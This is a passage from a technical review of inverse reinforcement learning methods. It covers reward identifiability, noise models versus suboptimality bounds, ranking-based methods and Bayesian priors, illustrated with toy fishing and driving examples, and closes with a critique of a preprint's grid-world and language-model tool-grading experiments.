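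The relative error in the estimate of D is smallest when βD is about 2.4, which means the demonstrator picks the worse spot about one morning in twelve. Someone with a much higher β almost never makes a mistake, so we can infer only that D is large compared with 1/β. Someone with a much lower β chooses almost at random, so their choices provide little information about D.

Some of this information remains when β is unknown. Suppose a driver takes the good road 90 per cent of the time at one fork and 70 per cent at another. The log odds are 2.20 and 0.85, so the good road's advantage is 2.6 times as large at the first fork, for any positive β that is the same at both forks. A bound on her total loss does not determine this ratio. If the model also allowed her a bias of her own, the log odds would again be uninformative.

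### Two demonstrators, one reward

When choices affect later states, frequencies no longer measure reward differences directly, because an action may be attractive for what it pays now or for where it leads. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe exactly what remains unknown. If an entropy-regularised demonstrator has a known β and policy π, the possible rewards are

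r(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) v(s′),

where v can be any function of the state. The formula resembles the one Metelli and colleagues derived for an optimal demonstrator, but the unknown penalty −ζ(s,a) has become (1/β) log π(a|s), which an analyst can estimate from the data. Only one unknown number per state remains.

We can determine these numbers by observing a second demonstrator with the same reward but a different discount factor. The table shows how often entropy-regularised anglers with β = 1 walk when in the car park and stay when at the lake, under the angler's original reward and under the version that potential-based shaping produced with γ = 0.8.

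| Discount factor | Reward of 1 for staying | Reward of 4 for walking, −5 for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | walks 64%, stays 83% | walks 64%, stays 83% |
| 0.4 | walks 57%, stays 78% | walks 92%, stays 97% |

The patient angler behaves the same way under both rewards. The impatient one cares less about what follows the walk, so he walks much more often if the walk itself is rewarding. The analyst can work out which reward the anglers have by watching both of them.

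Cao and colleagues give a condition under which two demonstrators determine the reward up to an added constant. It is hard to check directly, but Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a calculation. For every state-action pair, both demonstrators must yield the same reward, which gives one linear equation in the unknown values v₁ and v₂. With S states there are 2S unknowns. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the matrix that stacks the blocks

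[ I − γ₁P_a¹   I − γ₂P_a² ]

for all actions a has rank 2S − 1. Here P_a¹ and P_a² hold the transition probabilities in the two environments when the agent always takes action a. For the two anglers, the matrix has four rows and four columns, and its rank is 3, as required.

These theorems assume that β is known, but the anglers' choices also show whether their β values are equal. The log odds are 0.60 for walking and 1.60 for staying for the patient angler, and 0.27 and 1.27 for the impatient one, so the difference is 1 for both. Because the two choices lead to the same places from either state, future rewards cancel out of this difference, leaving β times a fixed combination of rewards. If the impatient angler's β were 2, his difference would be 2. We can therefore identify the anglers' relative skill here without knowing the reward, as long as neither has a bias of his own.

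The rank condition fails when part of the state changes regardless of what anyone does. In the two-fork example, the fork a driver meets next is random. Adding the same amount of reward to both roads at one fork doesn't change any driver's behaviour, so it cannot be detected however many drivers are observed. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the next fork is random, but it would matter if drivers could choose which fork to visit.

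Rolland and colleagues therefore give a second, weaker test, which checks whether every reward that fits the observed demonstrators also leads to an optimal policy in a given new environment. They tried it on a grid with 400 states and random wind, where the reward is never identifiable. After four demonstrators had acted under different winds, more demonstrators added nothing, and the recovered reward was good enough to train an optimal policy for a wind none of them had experienced. In a model of company investment, the rank was 552, below the 799 required for the reward to be identifiable. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of output, capital and investment made it fully identifiable.

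These results assume that the policies and transition probabilities are known exactly. Cao and colleagues note that a nearly singular matrix magnifies estimation errors, so two demonstrators in very similar environments may not determine the reward in practice even if they do in theory. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives finite-sample guarantees for a single environment, but only for one of the possible rewards, selected by least squares. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people do not follow the entropy-regularised model. Their results extend to a wider class of regularisers, but they leave open whether any of these describes people better.

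### Learning from rankings

An analyst may find it easier to say which of two demonstrations is better than to estimate how skilled each demonstrator is. T-REX, the method in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), learns a reward from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It applies a noise model to the comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. If r(τ) is the total reward along trajectory τ, then the probability that τ_j ranks above τ_i is

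exp(r(τ_j)) / [exp(r(τ_i)) + exp(r(τ_j))].

T-REX fits a neural network reward function that makes the observed rankings likely, then trains an agent on that reward. On two of three simulated robot tasks, its agents clearly outperformed the demonstrations in every dataset.

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, which doesn't need a person to do the ranking. D-REX first trains a policy to copy the demonstrator. It then adds increasing amounts of random noise to this policy, records the trajectories, and ranks those with less noise above those with more. T-REX learns a reward from these rankings.

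D-REX assumes that demonstrators do better than random and that more noise makes them worse. This holds for Anna, whose share of mornings at the jetty falls from 90 per cent towards 50 as noise increases. But noise improves Ben's performance, raising his share from 20 per cent towards 50. D-REX would rank his noisier trajectories lower and learn to prefer the reeds. Cara does exactly as well as a random driver, so noise does not change her average return. D-REX would still rank her noise-free trajectories highest and learn to prefer the bad road at the second fork.

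Brown and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition for an agent trained on a learned reward to outperform the demonstrators. Let e be the largest error in the learned reward, and let returns be scaled by 1 − γ. If training finds the best policy for the learned reward, it is enough that the demonstrators' returns fall short of the optimal return by more than 2e on average. The learned reward can overstate the return of the agent's policy by at most e and understate the return of the optimal policy by at most e, so the agent's return is at most 2e below optimal. Their full condition includes a further term for policies that are not optimal under the learned reward.

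Poor demonstrators are therefore easier to beat. The maximum-entropy method estimates D = 0.20 for Anna and Ben, which is 0.30 below the true value. This is an error of 0.15 in the reward for each spot, so the agent loses at most 0.30. This bound guarantees an improvement on Ben, whose gap is 0.4, but not on Anna, whose gap is 0.05. The agent also beats Anna, because getting the sign of D right is enough. The theorem applies to any method of learning rewards and does not show that rankings make the error small.

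Brown and colleagues give a reason to expect rankings to help. A strict preference rules out the constant reward, and every comparison excludes rewards that would reverse its order. If comparisons cut the set of possible rewards in random directions, each would halve the set on average, and seven would remove 99 per cent of it. They acknowledge that random cuts are infeasible in practice. D-REX's comparisons all come from versions of the same policy with different amounts of noise.

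### A ranking with a missing comparison

Correct comparisons can still lead to the wrong reward. Kim and colleagues construct an example with one state and three actions, which at the lake could be fishing from the jetty, the reeds or the pier. Only the jetty has any reward, and it pays 1. One demonstrator always picks the jetty. Two others pick it 5 per cent of the time and otherwise go to the reeds, and a fourth always picks the pier. The analyst knows that each of the first three outperforms the fourth, which is true, and scores each demonstrator by its expected reward. The log-likelihood is

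2 log σ(0.05 r(jetty) + 0.95 r(reeds) − r(pier)) + log σ(r(jetty) − r(pier)).

If the rewards must be non-negative and sum to one, this is largest when all the reward is on the reeds. The reeds account for most of the behaviour that wins two comparisons, and the jetty for the behaviour that wins one. Under the estimated reward, the optimal demonstrator has a gap of 1, the largest possible. If the two middling demonstrators picked the jetty 10 per cent of the time, the jetty's estimated reward would still be only 0.07.

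The suboptimality bounds avoid the error because Kim and colleagues declare a bound of zero for the first demonstrator, so no spot can be better than the jetty. That bound also implies that the first demonstrator does at least as well as the middling ones, a comparison that the ranking method never receives. A complete ranking would have included a comparison in which the first demonstrator beats one of the middling ones, and adding just that one raises the jetty's estimated reward to 0.94.

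With D-REX, such a comparison can instead be missing because the method never compares trajectories with the same amount of noise. If a demonstrator usually picks the reeds but sometimes picks the jetty, D-REX does not learn which of these noise-free choices was better, however many trajectories it generates.

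## A probability distribution over the size of the shortfall

A suboptimality bound, so far treated here as an alternative to a noise model, is itself a crude statement about likelihood. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each reward by the likelihood of the observed behaviour under that reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the likelihood is one whenever the demonstrator's gap is within its bound, and zero otherwise. Rewards outside the feasible reward set defined by Kim and colleagues then get zero posterior probability, and those inside keep their prior proportions, so the posterior is the prior truncated to that set.

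At the lake, the bounds for Anna and Ben confine the jetty's advantage D to [−0.11, 0.5]. An analyst who initially considered every value from −1 to 1 equally probable would now give the jetty a probability of 0.5/0.61, or 82 per cent, of being better. The interval alone doesn't settle whether the jetty is better, so this preference comes entirely from the prior. A second analyst, who initially considered each negative value twice as probable as each positive one, would arrive at 69 per cent. If the anglers' habits stay the same, watching them for longer would not bring the two probabilities closer.

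### Making the bound uncertain

Under a truncated prior with a bound of 0.1, a reward under which Anna loses 0.099 keeps its full weight, and one under which she loses 0.101 gets none. Few analysts know a demonstrator well enough to justify such a sharp cutoff. In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) replace the fixed bound with a probability distribution over ε. They call the usual Boltzmann model "rather awkward and hard to justify" and consider it more natural to specify how close to optimal the demonstrator probably is.

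Their method first infers the demonstrator's policy from the observed actions. A prior over policies, updated on the data, gives a posterior over policies, and no reward enters this step. The analyst then chooses a prior for ε. With an exponential prior of rate κ, the probability that ε exceeds x is exp(−κx), and the average ε is 1/κ. For each policy π and each ε, let R(π, ε) be the set of rewards under which the policy's gap is below ε. The method spreads probability over this set in proportion to some base measure, such as a uniform one. The posterior probability of any collection B of rewards is then the average

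P(B | data) = E[ size(B ∩ R(π, ε)) / size(R(π, ε)) ],

with π drawn from the posterior over policies and ε from its prior. If the analyst knows both π and ε, this is the truncated prior again.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf assume that ε has the same distribution for every policy, so observing the demonstrator changes beliefs about the reward but never about the demonstrator's skill. They also measure the gap from the worst starting state and leave returns unscaled, which changes only the units in the lake example.

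### The loss matrix

The average is easy to compute when the list of candidate rewards is finite. The algorithm samples K policies from the posterior and calculates each policy's gap under each reward, which gives a matrix with one row per policy and one column per reward. The sets of rewards change only when ε crosses a value in the matrix, so the integral over ε becomes a sum over the intervals between these values. The interval from ε₁ to ε₂ has weight exp(−κε₁) − exp(−κε₂).

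Suppose an analyst has watched Anna only briefly and samples two policies, one that picks the jetty on 90 per cent of mornings and the other on 80 per cent. The candidates for D are −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and κ is 10, so the average shortfall is 0.1.

| | D = −0.5 | D = 0 | D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, jetty on 90% of mornings | 0.45 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Gap, jetty on 80% of mornings | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 |
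| Posterior probability | 0.5% | 75% | 24% |

For the first policy, ε is below 0.05 with probability 0.39, in which case only D = 0 is in the set. With probability 0.60, ε is between 0.05 and 0.45, and D = 0 and D = 0.5 share the weight equally. With probability 0.01, all three values of D share it. The second row works the same way, and the posterior is the average of the two.

The constant reward ranks far above the others because it belongs to every set. Whatever the data, no other reward can have a higher density relative to the base measure. Suppose D can take any value from −1 to 1 and the analyst knows that Anna picks the jetty on 90 per cent of mornings. The jetty is then better with probability 87 per cent, but the density still peaks at zero.

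This matters less than it seems, because Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf choose the policy with the highest expected return, averaged over the posterior, rather than selecting the most probable reward. A constant reward makes no policy better than another, so it does not affect the choice. The average D is 0.12 in the table and 0.26 in the continuous version, and in both cases the analyst fishes from the jetty.

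Because the list is finite, a sampled policy can have a positive gap under every candidate. The set is then empty for small ε, and the formula divides by zero. Including a constant reward in the list avoids this.

### What the experiments tested

For rewards between 0 and 1, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf state that sampling K policies gives an expected error in the value function of at most

(2 + ½√(log K)) / ((1 − γ)√K).

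With γ at 0.95 and 10,000 samples, the bound on sampling error is 0.70, on a scale where values can reach 20. The proof applies a probability inequality to one state and wrongly treats the result as holding for all states at once. Correcting this adds a term that grows slowly with the number of states, and for a five-state problem the bound rises only to 0.75. The bound covers sampling error but does not establish that the prior on ε was sensible.

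The experiments with this prior used a standard test problem, a chain of five states. The demonstrator was a learning algorithm that acted at random 1 per cent of the time. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf compared the optimality prior with a Boltzmann model fitted by sampling and with a simple imitator. When data were plentiful, the optimality prior consistently did better than the imitator, while the Boltzmann sampler converged slowly. This is because the Boltzmann sampler draws rewards and inverse temperatures from its prior and weights them by the likelihood, so with a long demonstration almost every draw has negligible weight. The method with the optimality prior instead draws policies that already fit the data.

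This tested the computation more than the assumption, because a demonstrator who is nearly always right poses little difficulty for either model. A larger experiment used erratic demonstrators on random decision problems, with 20 tasks and one 50-step demonstration for each, but it tested only the Boltzmann version, on demonstrators who followed the Boltzmann rule.

### Ten unlikely shortfalls

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf usually let each demonstration have its own reward, drawn from a shared distribution. If all the demonstrators want the same thing, a simple extension is to weight each candidate reward by the probability that every demonstrator's ε is at least as large as its gap. With independent exponential priors, the weight of a reward is the prior times

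exp(−Σ_k κ_k × gap_k).

The logarithm of this distribution resembles the Boltzmann log-likelihood, applied to whole policies instead of single actions. In both, the demonstrator's return counts in a reward's favour, but this one subtracts the best achievable return instead of a sum over all the alternatives.

The extension also brings back a weakness of the noise models. Suppose Anna's average shortfall is 0.1, and an analyst who knows nothing about the ten anglers in the reeds gives each of their shortfalls an exponential prior with a mean of 1. Based on Anna's choice alone, the probability that the jetty is better is 85 per cent. Including the ten anglers lowers it to 45 per cent, and eight would be enough to make the odds even. With fixed bounds of 0.1 for Anna and 1 for the others, the probability stays at 90 per cent however many anglers are in the reeds.

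An exponential prior always favours small shortfalls over large ones. If the jetty is better, each of the ten demonstrators has a fairly large shortfall, and the formula treats these shortfalls as independent, so it multiplies their low probabilities together. A bound of 1 has no effect, whereas a distribution with an average of 1 makes the jetty less probable with each of these demonstrators.

### Grading rewards without probabilities

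*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) also grades rewards by the size of the shortfall, but without a prior. For an optimal demonstrator, a reward's score is the demonstrator's suboptimality gap under it, and lower is better. In the paper's example, someone who could have had cake or soup eats a muffin. One candidate reward gives 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup. Another gives 1 for the cake and 0 for the other two. The feasible reward set excludes both, because under either one the person should have eaten the cake. Their scores, 0.01 and 1, reflect how much better the first reward explains the choice.

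For a suboptimal demonstrator, the analyst states a range [L, U] for the gap, and the score is the distance from the gap to that range:

- L − gap, if the gap is below L
- 0, if the gap is within the range
- gap − U, if the gap is above U

With a range of 0 to 0.1 for Anna, D = −0.12 scores 0.008 and D = −1 scores 0.8. An algorithm accepts every reward whose score is at most some threshold Δ. When L is zero, this is the same as raising the bound from U to U + Δ, so grading does not create a new kind of set. Grading has the advantage that a small error in the data causes only a small error in the score.

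Suppose an optimal angler visits 1,000 lakes equally often, and the jetty's advantage D is the same at every lake. If he always picks the jetty, D can be anything from 0 to 1. If he picks the reeds at just one lake, the two spots must be equally good there, so D is zero everywhere. An analyst who has not seen him at that lake cannot tell these cases apart. Lazzati and colleagues use this construction to prove that accurately estimating the feasible set can require at least one observation of the demonstrator for every state, even in linear decision problems, where a short list of known features determines both rewards and transitions. However, the score of D = 1 differs by only 0.001 between always picking the jetty and picking the reeds at one lake.

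They extend the theorem to suboptimal demonstrators, but the construction is less worrying in that case. With a bound of 0.1, D ranges from −0.1 to 1 if the angler always picks the jetty, and from −0.1001 to 1 if he makes the one exception. An algorithm needs data from every lake only if the analyst requires it to distinguish these two ranges. In this example, a positive bound already provides most of the stability that grading is meant to add.

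### Scoring one reward at a time

The algorithm, CATY-IRL, takes one candidate reward and estimates two numbers. The first is the demonstrator's return, averaged over recorded trajectories. The second is the best achievable return. To estimate it, the algorithm explores the environment before it receives the reward, until it can plan well for any reward. Neither estimate requires knowing what the demonstrator does in every state.

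For N candidate rewards between 0 and 1 and tasks of H steps, estimating all the demonstrator's returns to within η/2, with probability at least 1 − δ/2, takes about

(2H²/η²) log(4N/δ)

trajectories. With ten steps, η = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, one reward needs about 2,950 trajectories and a thousand rewards need about 8,500. The number of states does not appear.

The number of episodes needed for exploration generally grows with the square of the number of states. In linear problems with d features, Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm instead needs on the order of H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/η² episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. Their guarantees are the same for optimal and suboptimal demonstrators and do not depend on L or U, because an error in the gap changes its distance from a fixed range by at most the size of the error. If every score is accurate to within η, the algorithm can misclassify only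 rewards whose true score is within η of the threshold. Lowering the threshold by η prevents false acceptances, and raising it by η prevents false rejections.

CATY-IRL checks proposed rewards and does not search for good ones. When L is zero, a constant reward passes with a perfect score. A low score also gives no information about policies other than the demonstrator's. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin and 1 for the soup also scores 0.01, but an agent trained on it would eat soup, which the person may detest. If exploration is impossible and nobody has tried some action, its consequences and the best achievable return are unknown. In that case, Lazzati and colleagues calculate a best and a worst score for each reward, but they report no experiments.

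The score also depends on the scale of the reward. Dividing the demonstrator's return by the best achievable return gives a ratio of 0.75/0.80 = 0.94 for the dawdling angler, and this ratio stays the same when all rewards double. But adding 1 to every reward, which does not change anyone's preferences, raises it to 0.97.

### The same score with an entropy bonus

Lazzati and colleagues suggest using the same score for entropy-regularised demonstrators, with the entropy bonus included in both returns. This version leads straight to the MaxEnt estimator. In a problem with one state, the regularised gap equals

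(1/β) Σ_a p(a) log[p(a)/π(a)],

where p(a) is how often the demonstrator takes action a and π(a) is the probability that the Boltzmann model predicts. The reward affects only π, so the reward with the smallest regularised gap is the one that maximises Σ p(a) log π(a), the average log-likelihood. *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (2021) includes a lemma that extends the identity to many states, weighting each state by how often the demonstrator visits it.

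The MaxEnt estimator therefore minimises a suboptimality gap, the same kind of quantity that a bound limits, but it includes an entropy bonus in the return. This bonus makes the estimator penalise a constant reward, under which the best regularised policy chooses at random to collect the full bonus. Anna mostly sticks to the jetty, so her regularised return is 0.074 below that policy's when β is 5.

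### From an inverse temperature to a bound

A Boltzmann demonstrator's ordinary gap also has a limit, which follows from the entropy bonus. Consider one state with n actions. *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017) sets out the basic result that the Boltzmann policy π maximises

Σ_a π(a)Q(a) + (1/β) × entropy(π).

Always taking the best action is one of the alternatives. It scores max Q and has no entropy, so the Boltzmann policy must do at least as well:

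Σ_a π(a)Q(a) + (1/β) × entropy(π) ≥ max Q.

The entropy of a choice among n actions is at most log n, so the loss max Q − Σ π(a)Q(a) is at most (log n)/β.

In a problem with many states, suppose Q is the return from acting optimally after the current choice. The performance difference lemma, which *A Dual Approach* also states, says that the gap in scaled return is the average of these one-state losses, weighted by the time the demonstrator spends in each state. An average of numbers that are each at most (log n)/β is itself at most (log n)/β, so

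ε = (log n)/β

is a valid bound. If the demonstrator instead maximises return plus the entropy bonus over the whole future, the bound still holds. By a lemma in *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024), the bonus adds at most (log n)/(β(1 − γ)) to any value, and multiplying by 1 − γ gives the same expression.

With two actions whose values differ by D, the expected loss is D/(1 + exp(βD)), which is largest when βD is about 1.28. The demonstrator then errs 22 per cent of the time and loses 0.28/β on average, compared with the general limit of 0.69/β. The limit is loose because it assumes maximum entropy, which occurs only when the two actions are equally good and a mistake loses no value. It stays loose with more actions. With one good action and 99 equally bad ones, the expected loss can reach 2.63/β, while the limit is 4.61/β.

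With β at 1, the angler who starts in the car park loses 0.25 if he values each action by assuming he will act optimally afterwards. If he instead maximises return plus the entropy bonus, he loses 0.30, so the tighter figure of 0.28/β applies only to the first model. With β at 5, the loss under the first model drops to 0.003, far below the limit of 0.14. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that for a fixed reward the loss falls exponentially as β rises, at a rate that depends on how much return the least harmful mistake loses. An analyst who does not know the reward can't use this faster rate, because under some candidate rewards the actions differ by the amount that makes the loss 0.28/β.

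The conversion discards much of the noise model's information. If Anna's β is 5, her choices imply that D is 0.44. For the same β, the general limit gives a bound of 0.139 and an interval of [−0.15, 1], which puts no cap on the jetty's advantage. The tighter two-action limit gives a bound of 0.056 and an interval of [−0.06, 0.56]. In exchange, the analyst no longer has to assume that Anna's mistakes follow the Boltzmann rule, only that the shortfall they cause is no larger than the rule allows.

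### Why a bound does not determine a noise model

Solving the formula for β gives β = (log n)/ε, but nothing guarantees that the demonstrator behaves as the model with that β predicts. Cara, one of the drivers at the two forks, has a bound of 0.2, which gives a β of 3.5. Under the true reward, the model then predicts that Cara takes the good road 80 per cent of the time at each fork. Cara always takes it at the first fork and never at the second. The bound is true, but the model assigns a probability of one in ten million to Cara's choices on ten consecutive visits to the second fork.

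A bound limits the total loss from mistakes but leaves open which mistakes occur and how often, so many noise models are consistent with it, and they lead to different conclusions. Suppose every habit within Anna's bound of 0.1 is equally likely. If D were 1, she would have to pick the jetty on at least 90 per cent of mornings, whereas if D were 0.05 she could do anything. Her actual 90 per cent is therefore ten times as likely under D = 1 as under D = 0.05, because only a tenth as many habits fall within the bound. With a uniform prior on D, the average estimate of D is 0.64 and the jetty is better with probability 98 per cent. With the truncated prior, which gives every permitted habit a likelihood of one, the average is 0.44 and the probability is 90 per cent.

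Jeon, Milli and Dragan's maximum-entropy argument for the Boltzmann rule yields a single model, but it requires knowing the exact average shortfall, whereas a bound gives only an upper limit.

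## Two direct comparisons: a grid world and a language model using tools

In their May 2026 preprint, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues test their feasible-set method against the MaxEnt estimator on a grid with hidden shortcuts and on a set of arithmetic problems in which a language model learns to grade tool calls. The feasible-set method did much better on both, but the design of the tests makes it hard to tell how much the suboptimality bounds contributed.

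### Twenty portals

The grid has 20 by 20 cells and 20 portals, with the goal in one corner. Each trip starts in a random cell. The agent can move in four directions or use a fifth action, IN, which takes it through a portal if the cell has an entrance and otherwise does nothing. The optimal policy takes the best action at every entrance. A demonstrator who doesn't know about a portal walks on from its entrance as if the grid had no portals.

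Kim and colleagues add demonstrators one at a time in two ways. With growing knowledge, demonstrator k knows the first k portals, so each new demonstrator is better than the last and the twentieth is optimal. With one portal each, demonstrator k knows only portal k, so new demonstrators add coverage but are no better than the others. Each demonstrator supplies 100 trajectories of 40 steps. The discount factor is 0.95, every bound is 0.1 and every β is 1.

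The linear program picks the feasible reward under which the average demonstrator outperforms a baseline policy by the most. Kim and colleagues then calculate the optimal policy's suboptimality gap under the reward each method learned. The table shows averages over 20 random maps.

| Demonstrators and method | Gap with 1 demonstrator | Gap with 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Growing knowledge, feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
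| Growing knowledge, MaxEnt | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each, feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each, MaxEnt | 0.564 | 0.550 |

With a single demonstrator, the two designs are the same, because that demonstrator knows only the first portal. The averages still differ by 0.04 for the feasible-set method and 0.03 for MaxEnt, a rough measure of how much results vary between sets of maps and trajectories. MaxEnt's improvement of 0.014 with one portal each is smaller than this variation, while the feasible-set method's improvements are about ten times as large as the variation.

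MaxEnt pools the demonstrators. When each knows only one portal, 19 out of 20 walk past any given entrance. Even in the growing-knowledge case, at most half know each of the last ten portals, and the optimal demonstrator has no more weight than the others. The linear program imposes each demonstrator's bound separately, so a good demonstrator's bound still holds however many worse demonstrators there are.

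### A score that a constant reward would win

The largest gap in a feasible reward set is a sensible measure of the whole set, but the gap doesn't work well for judging a single reward, because a constant reward has a gap of zero, the best possible score.

Even a reward chosen at random would do well. The occupancy measure sums to one, so neither a policy's return nor the gap can exceed the largest single reward. If we draw 2,000 non-negative rewards uniformly from all sets that sum to one, the largest is about 0.004 on average. The optimal policy's average gap would be no larger than that, which is smaller than every entry in the table except 0.002.

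The selection rule is designed to avoid such flat rewards, so the feasible-set method did not get its low scores by returning a constant. But the table does not show how useful the method's rewards are. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) uses a more informative measure in its own grid worlds. It calculates how much the best policy for the inferred reward loses under the true reward. Kim and colleagues could have done the same on a grid of 400 cells, but they report no such result.

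The measure also favours the linear program, which limits gaps directly, while MaxEnt does not. With growing knowledge and 20 demonstrators, one demonstrator is the optimal policy, so the program's constraints already cap that policy's estimated gap at 0.1.

The feasible-set method's gaps with one demonstrator are puzzlingly high. The program requires that demonstrator's return under the learned reward to be within 0.1 of the best achievable. The optimal policy's gap can therefore be at most 0.1 plus the amount by which the demonstrator outperforms it under that reward. A demonstrator heading for the goal takes each action in each cell at most once on the way, so each of these steps accounts for at most 1 − γ = 0.05 of its discounted time. It also arrives no sooner than the optimal policy. If both then do the same thing at the goal, the gap can't be much above 0.15, but the reported averages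 are 0.428 and 0.389.

One possible explanation is that the two policies take different actions at the goal, where the choice doesn't affect the task. A reward for the demonstrator's action there would make the optimal policy look bad. Another explanation is that the published figures use a different scale from the definitions. In either case, part of the decline in the table may be unrelated to learning about portals.

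### What each method knew about the demonstrators

Setting β to 1 is usually less restrictive than it looks, because a larger reward can make up for a low β. This is not possible with MaxEnt here, because the rewards must be non-negative and sum to one.

In the lake example, the jetty's advantage estimated from Anna's choices alone is 0.44 when β is 5. When β is 1, matching her choices would take an advantage of 2.2, but the scale ends at 1, so the estimate is 1 and the jetty gets all the reward. Something similar probably happens in the grid, where an average gap of 0.55 or more means that MaxEnt puts, on average, over half of the total reward on one of the 2,000 state-action pairs.

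A β that matched the declared bounds would be much higher than 1. A Boltzmann demonstrator's gap is at most (log n)/β for n actions, a limit that *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs* (2018) also gives in unscaled form. With five actions, this limit falls to 0.1 only when β is about 16. With β at 1, the limit is 1.61, which rules nothing out because no gap can exceed 1. The linear program therefore had a tight limit on every demonstrator's losses, while MaxEnt's noise model allowed for demonstrators acting almost at random. Kim and colleagues define their MaxEnt baseline so that β can depend on the declared bound, but they report runs only with β at 1.

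Ghosal and colleagues made this kind of comparison with simulated demonstrators who follow the Boltzmann rule. They tried a default β of 1, the true β, and a β fitted to the demonstrators' behaviour under four known rewards. When the demonstrators were very noisy, the fitted β did much better than the default and about as well as the true β.

The demonstrators in the portal grid always follow a plan, so a β of 1 is too low. Ghosal and colleagues found underestimates less harmful than overestimates, but that result does not hold in this grid. They average all candidate rewards, weighted by posterior probability, and a low β keeps many candidates in that average. The MaxEnt estimator keeps only the most likely reward, and when the scale is fixed, a low β pushes that reward to an extreme.

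Some of the difference between the methods probably comes from the bounds. Under a constant reward, MaxEnt predicts random behaviour, so the gradient of its log-likelihood is proportional to the demonstrators' average occupancy measure minus that of a random policy. The selection rule pushes the reward in the same direction when its baseline is random. Kim and colleagues recommend a random baseline as the default and probably used one in the grid. Both methods therefore start out favouring the same rewards, but the linear program must stay within the bounds. Running the selection rule without the bounds would show how much they matter, but the preprint does not include such a run.

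### Are the bounds true?

Kim and colleagues do not report the demonstrators' true gaps in the grid. All rewards must sum to one, so whether a bound of 0.1 is correct depends on how the true reward is spread over the actions at the goal.

Suppose the only reward is for taking one particular action at the goal. Every trip reaches the goal within 40 steps, so the demonstrator would have earned this reward throughout the 13 per cent of discounted time that the recordings omit. Even the optimal demonstrator then appears to exceed its suboptimality bound of 0.1, so the analyst will exclude the true reward unless they correct for the missing time.

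If all five actions at the goal are equally good instead, each has a reward of 0.2. Without portals, the best policy spends 41 per cent of its discounted time at the goal and earns only 0.08. Portals raise this somewhat, but almost any demonstrator would still satisfy a bound of 0.1, including one who never reaches the goal. A true bound of 0.1 therefore implies very little about skill, but it can still exclude more concentrated false rewards, since those produce larger gaps.

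### Grading tool calls

The second test uses arithmetic questions that take one to five steps. Each step is a call to one of five tools, which add, subtract, multiply, divide or raise to a power. A correct answer is a trace with one call per line. For example, "What is 3 plus 4, times 5?" needs two calls. In the simplified notation below, "previous" stands for the result of the line above.

| Trace | First line | Second line |
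|---|---|---|
| Correct | add(3, 4) | multiply(previous, 5) |
| Demonstrator who knows addition | add(3, 4) | unknown(previous, 5) |
| Demonstrator who knows multiplication | unknown(3, 4) | multiply(previous, 5) |
| Each of the other three demonstrators | unknown(3, 4) | unknown(previous, 5) |
| Baseline for the feasible-set method | unknown(3, 4) | unknown(previous, 5) |
| Flawed trace for scoring | add(3, 4) | divide(previous, 5) |

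Each of the five demonstrators knows one tool. When a line needs a different tool, the demonstrator writes the placeholder "unknown" with the correct numbers. A program generates all these traces.

Kim and colleagues train Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight language model, to score traces. They add an output that estimates the negative of each call's penalty, so the best possible call scores zero. They train the model for one pass over 2,000 tasks, again with all bounds at 0.1 and β at 1. The model never solves a problem itself, so the test evaluates the learned scores rather than an agent trained on them.

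On each of another 200 tasks, the model scores the correct trace and a trace with one wrong tool name. The win rate is the share of tasks in which the correct trace scores higher. Kim and colleagues chose this measure because measuring the suboptimality gap would require training another policy, and the gap depends on the scale of the learned scores.

Over ten runs, the feasible-set method's average win rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five. Its average over all numbers of demonstrators was 0.702, compared with 0.323 for MaxEnt. Random scores would give a win rate of 0.5. Kim and colleagues attribute that rate to a constant reward, but their formula counts only strictly higher scores as wins, so a constant reward would have a win rate of 0.

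### The baseline in the tool test

The feasible-set method also trains on the baseline trace, which MaxEnt does not use. This trace has "unknown" on every line, the mistake that all the demonstrators make. If all five take part, one of them writes the correct call on any given line and four write "unknown". MaxEnt trains only on these demonstrations, in which "unknown" outnumbers the correct call four to one. In the feasible-set method, subtracting the baseline from the demonstrators' average leaves a weight of +0.2 on the correct call and −0.2 on "unknown", so the selection rule favours the correct call on every line.

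We can separate the contributions of the baseline and the bounds with a simplified calculation. Treat each line as a separate choice, assume that the tools are equally common, and let x be the penalty for writing "unknown". The average demonstrator leads the baseline by 0.2x, and each demonstrator has a gap of 0.8x. With the weights Kim and colleagues use, training maximises

0.2x − (0.8x − 0.1)²

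once the gaps exceed the bound. The best x is 0.28, which gives each demonstrator a gap of 0.225, more than twice the declared bound. A different bound would change the size of x, but the correct call would still score higher than "unknown". The win rate depends only on which trace scores higher, so in this simplified version the useful information comes from the baseline.

In the test, the flawed trace uses a wrong arithmetic tool, such as division in place of multiplication, which is a mistake no demonstrator makes. To rank this trace below the correct one, the network has to generalise from other tasks.

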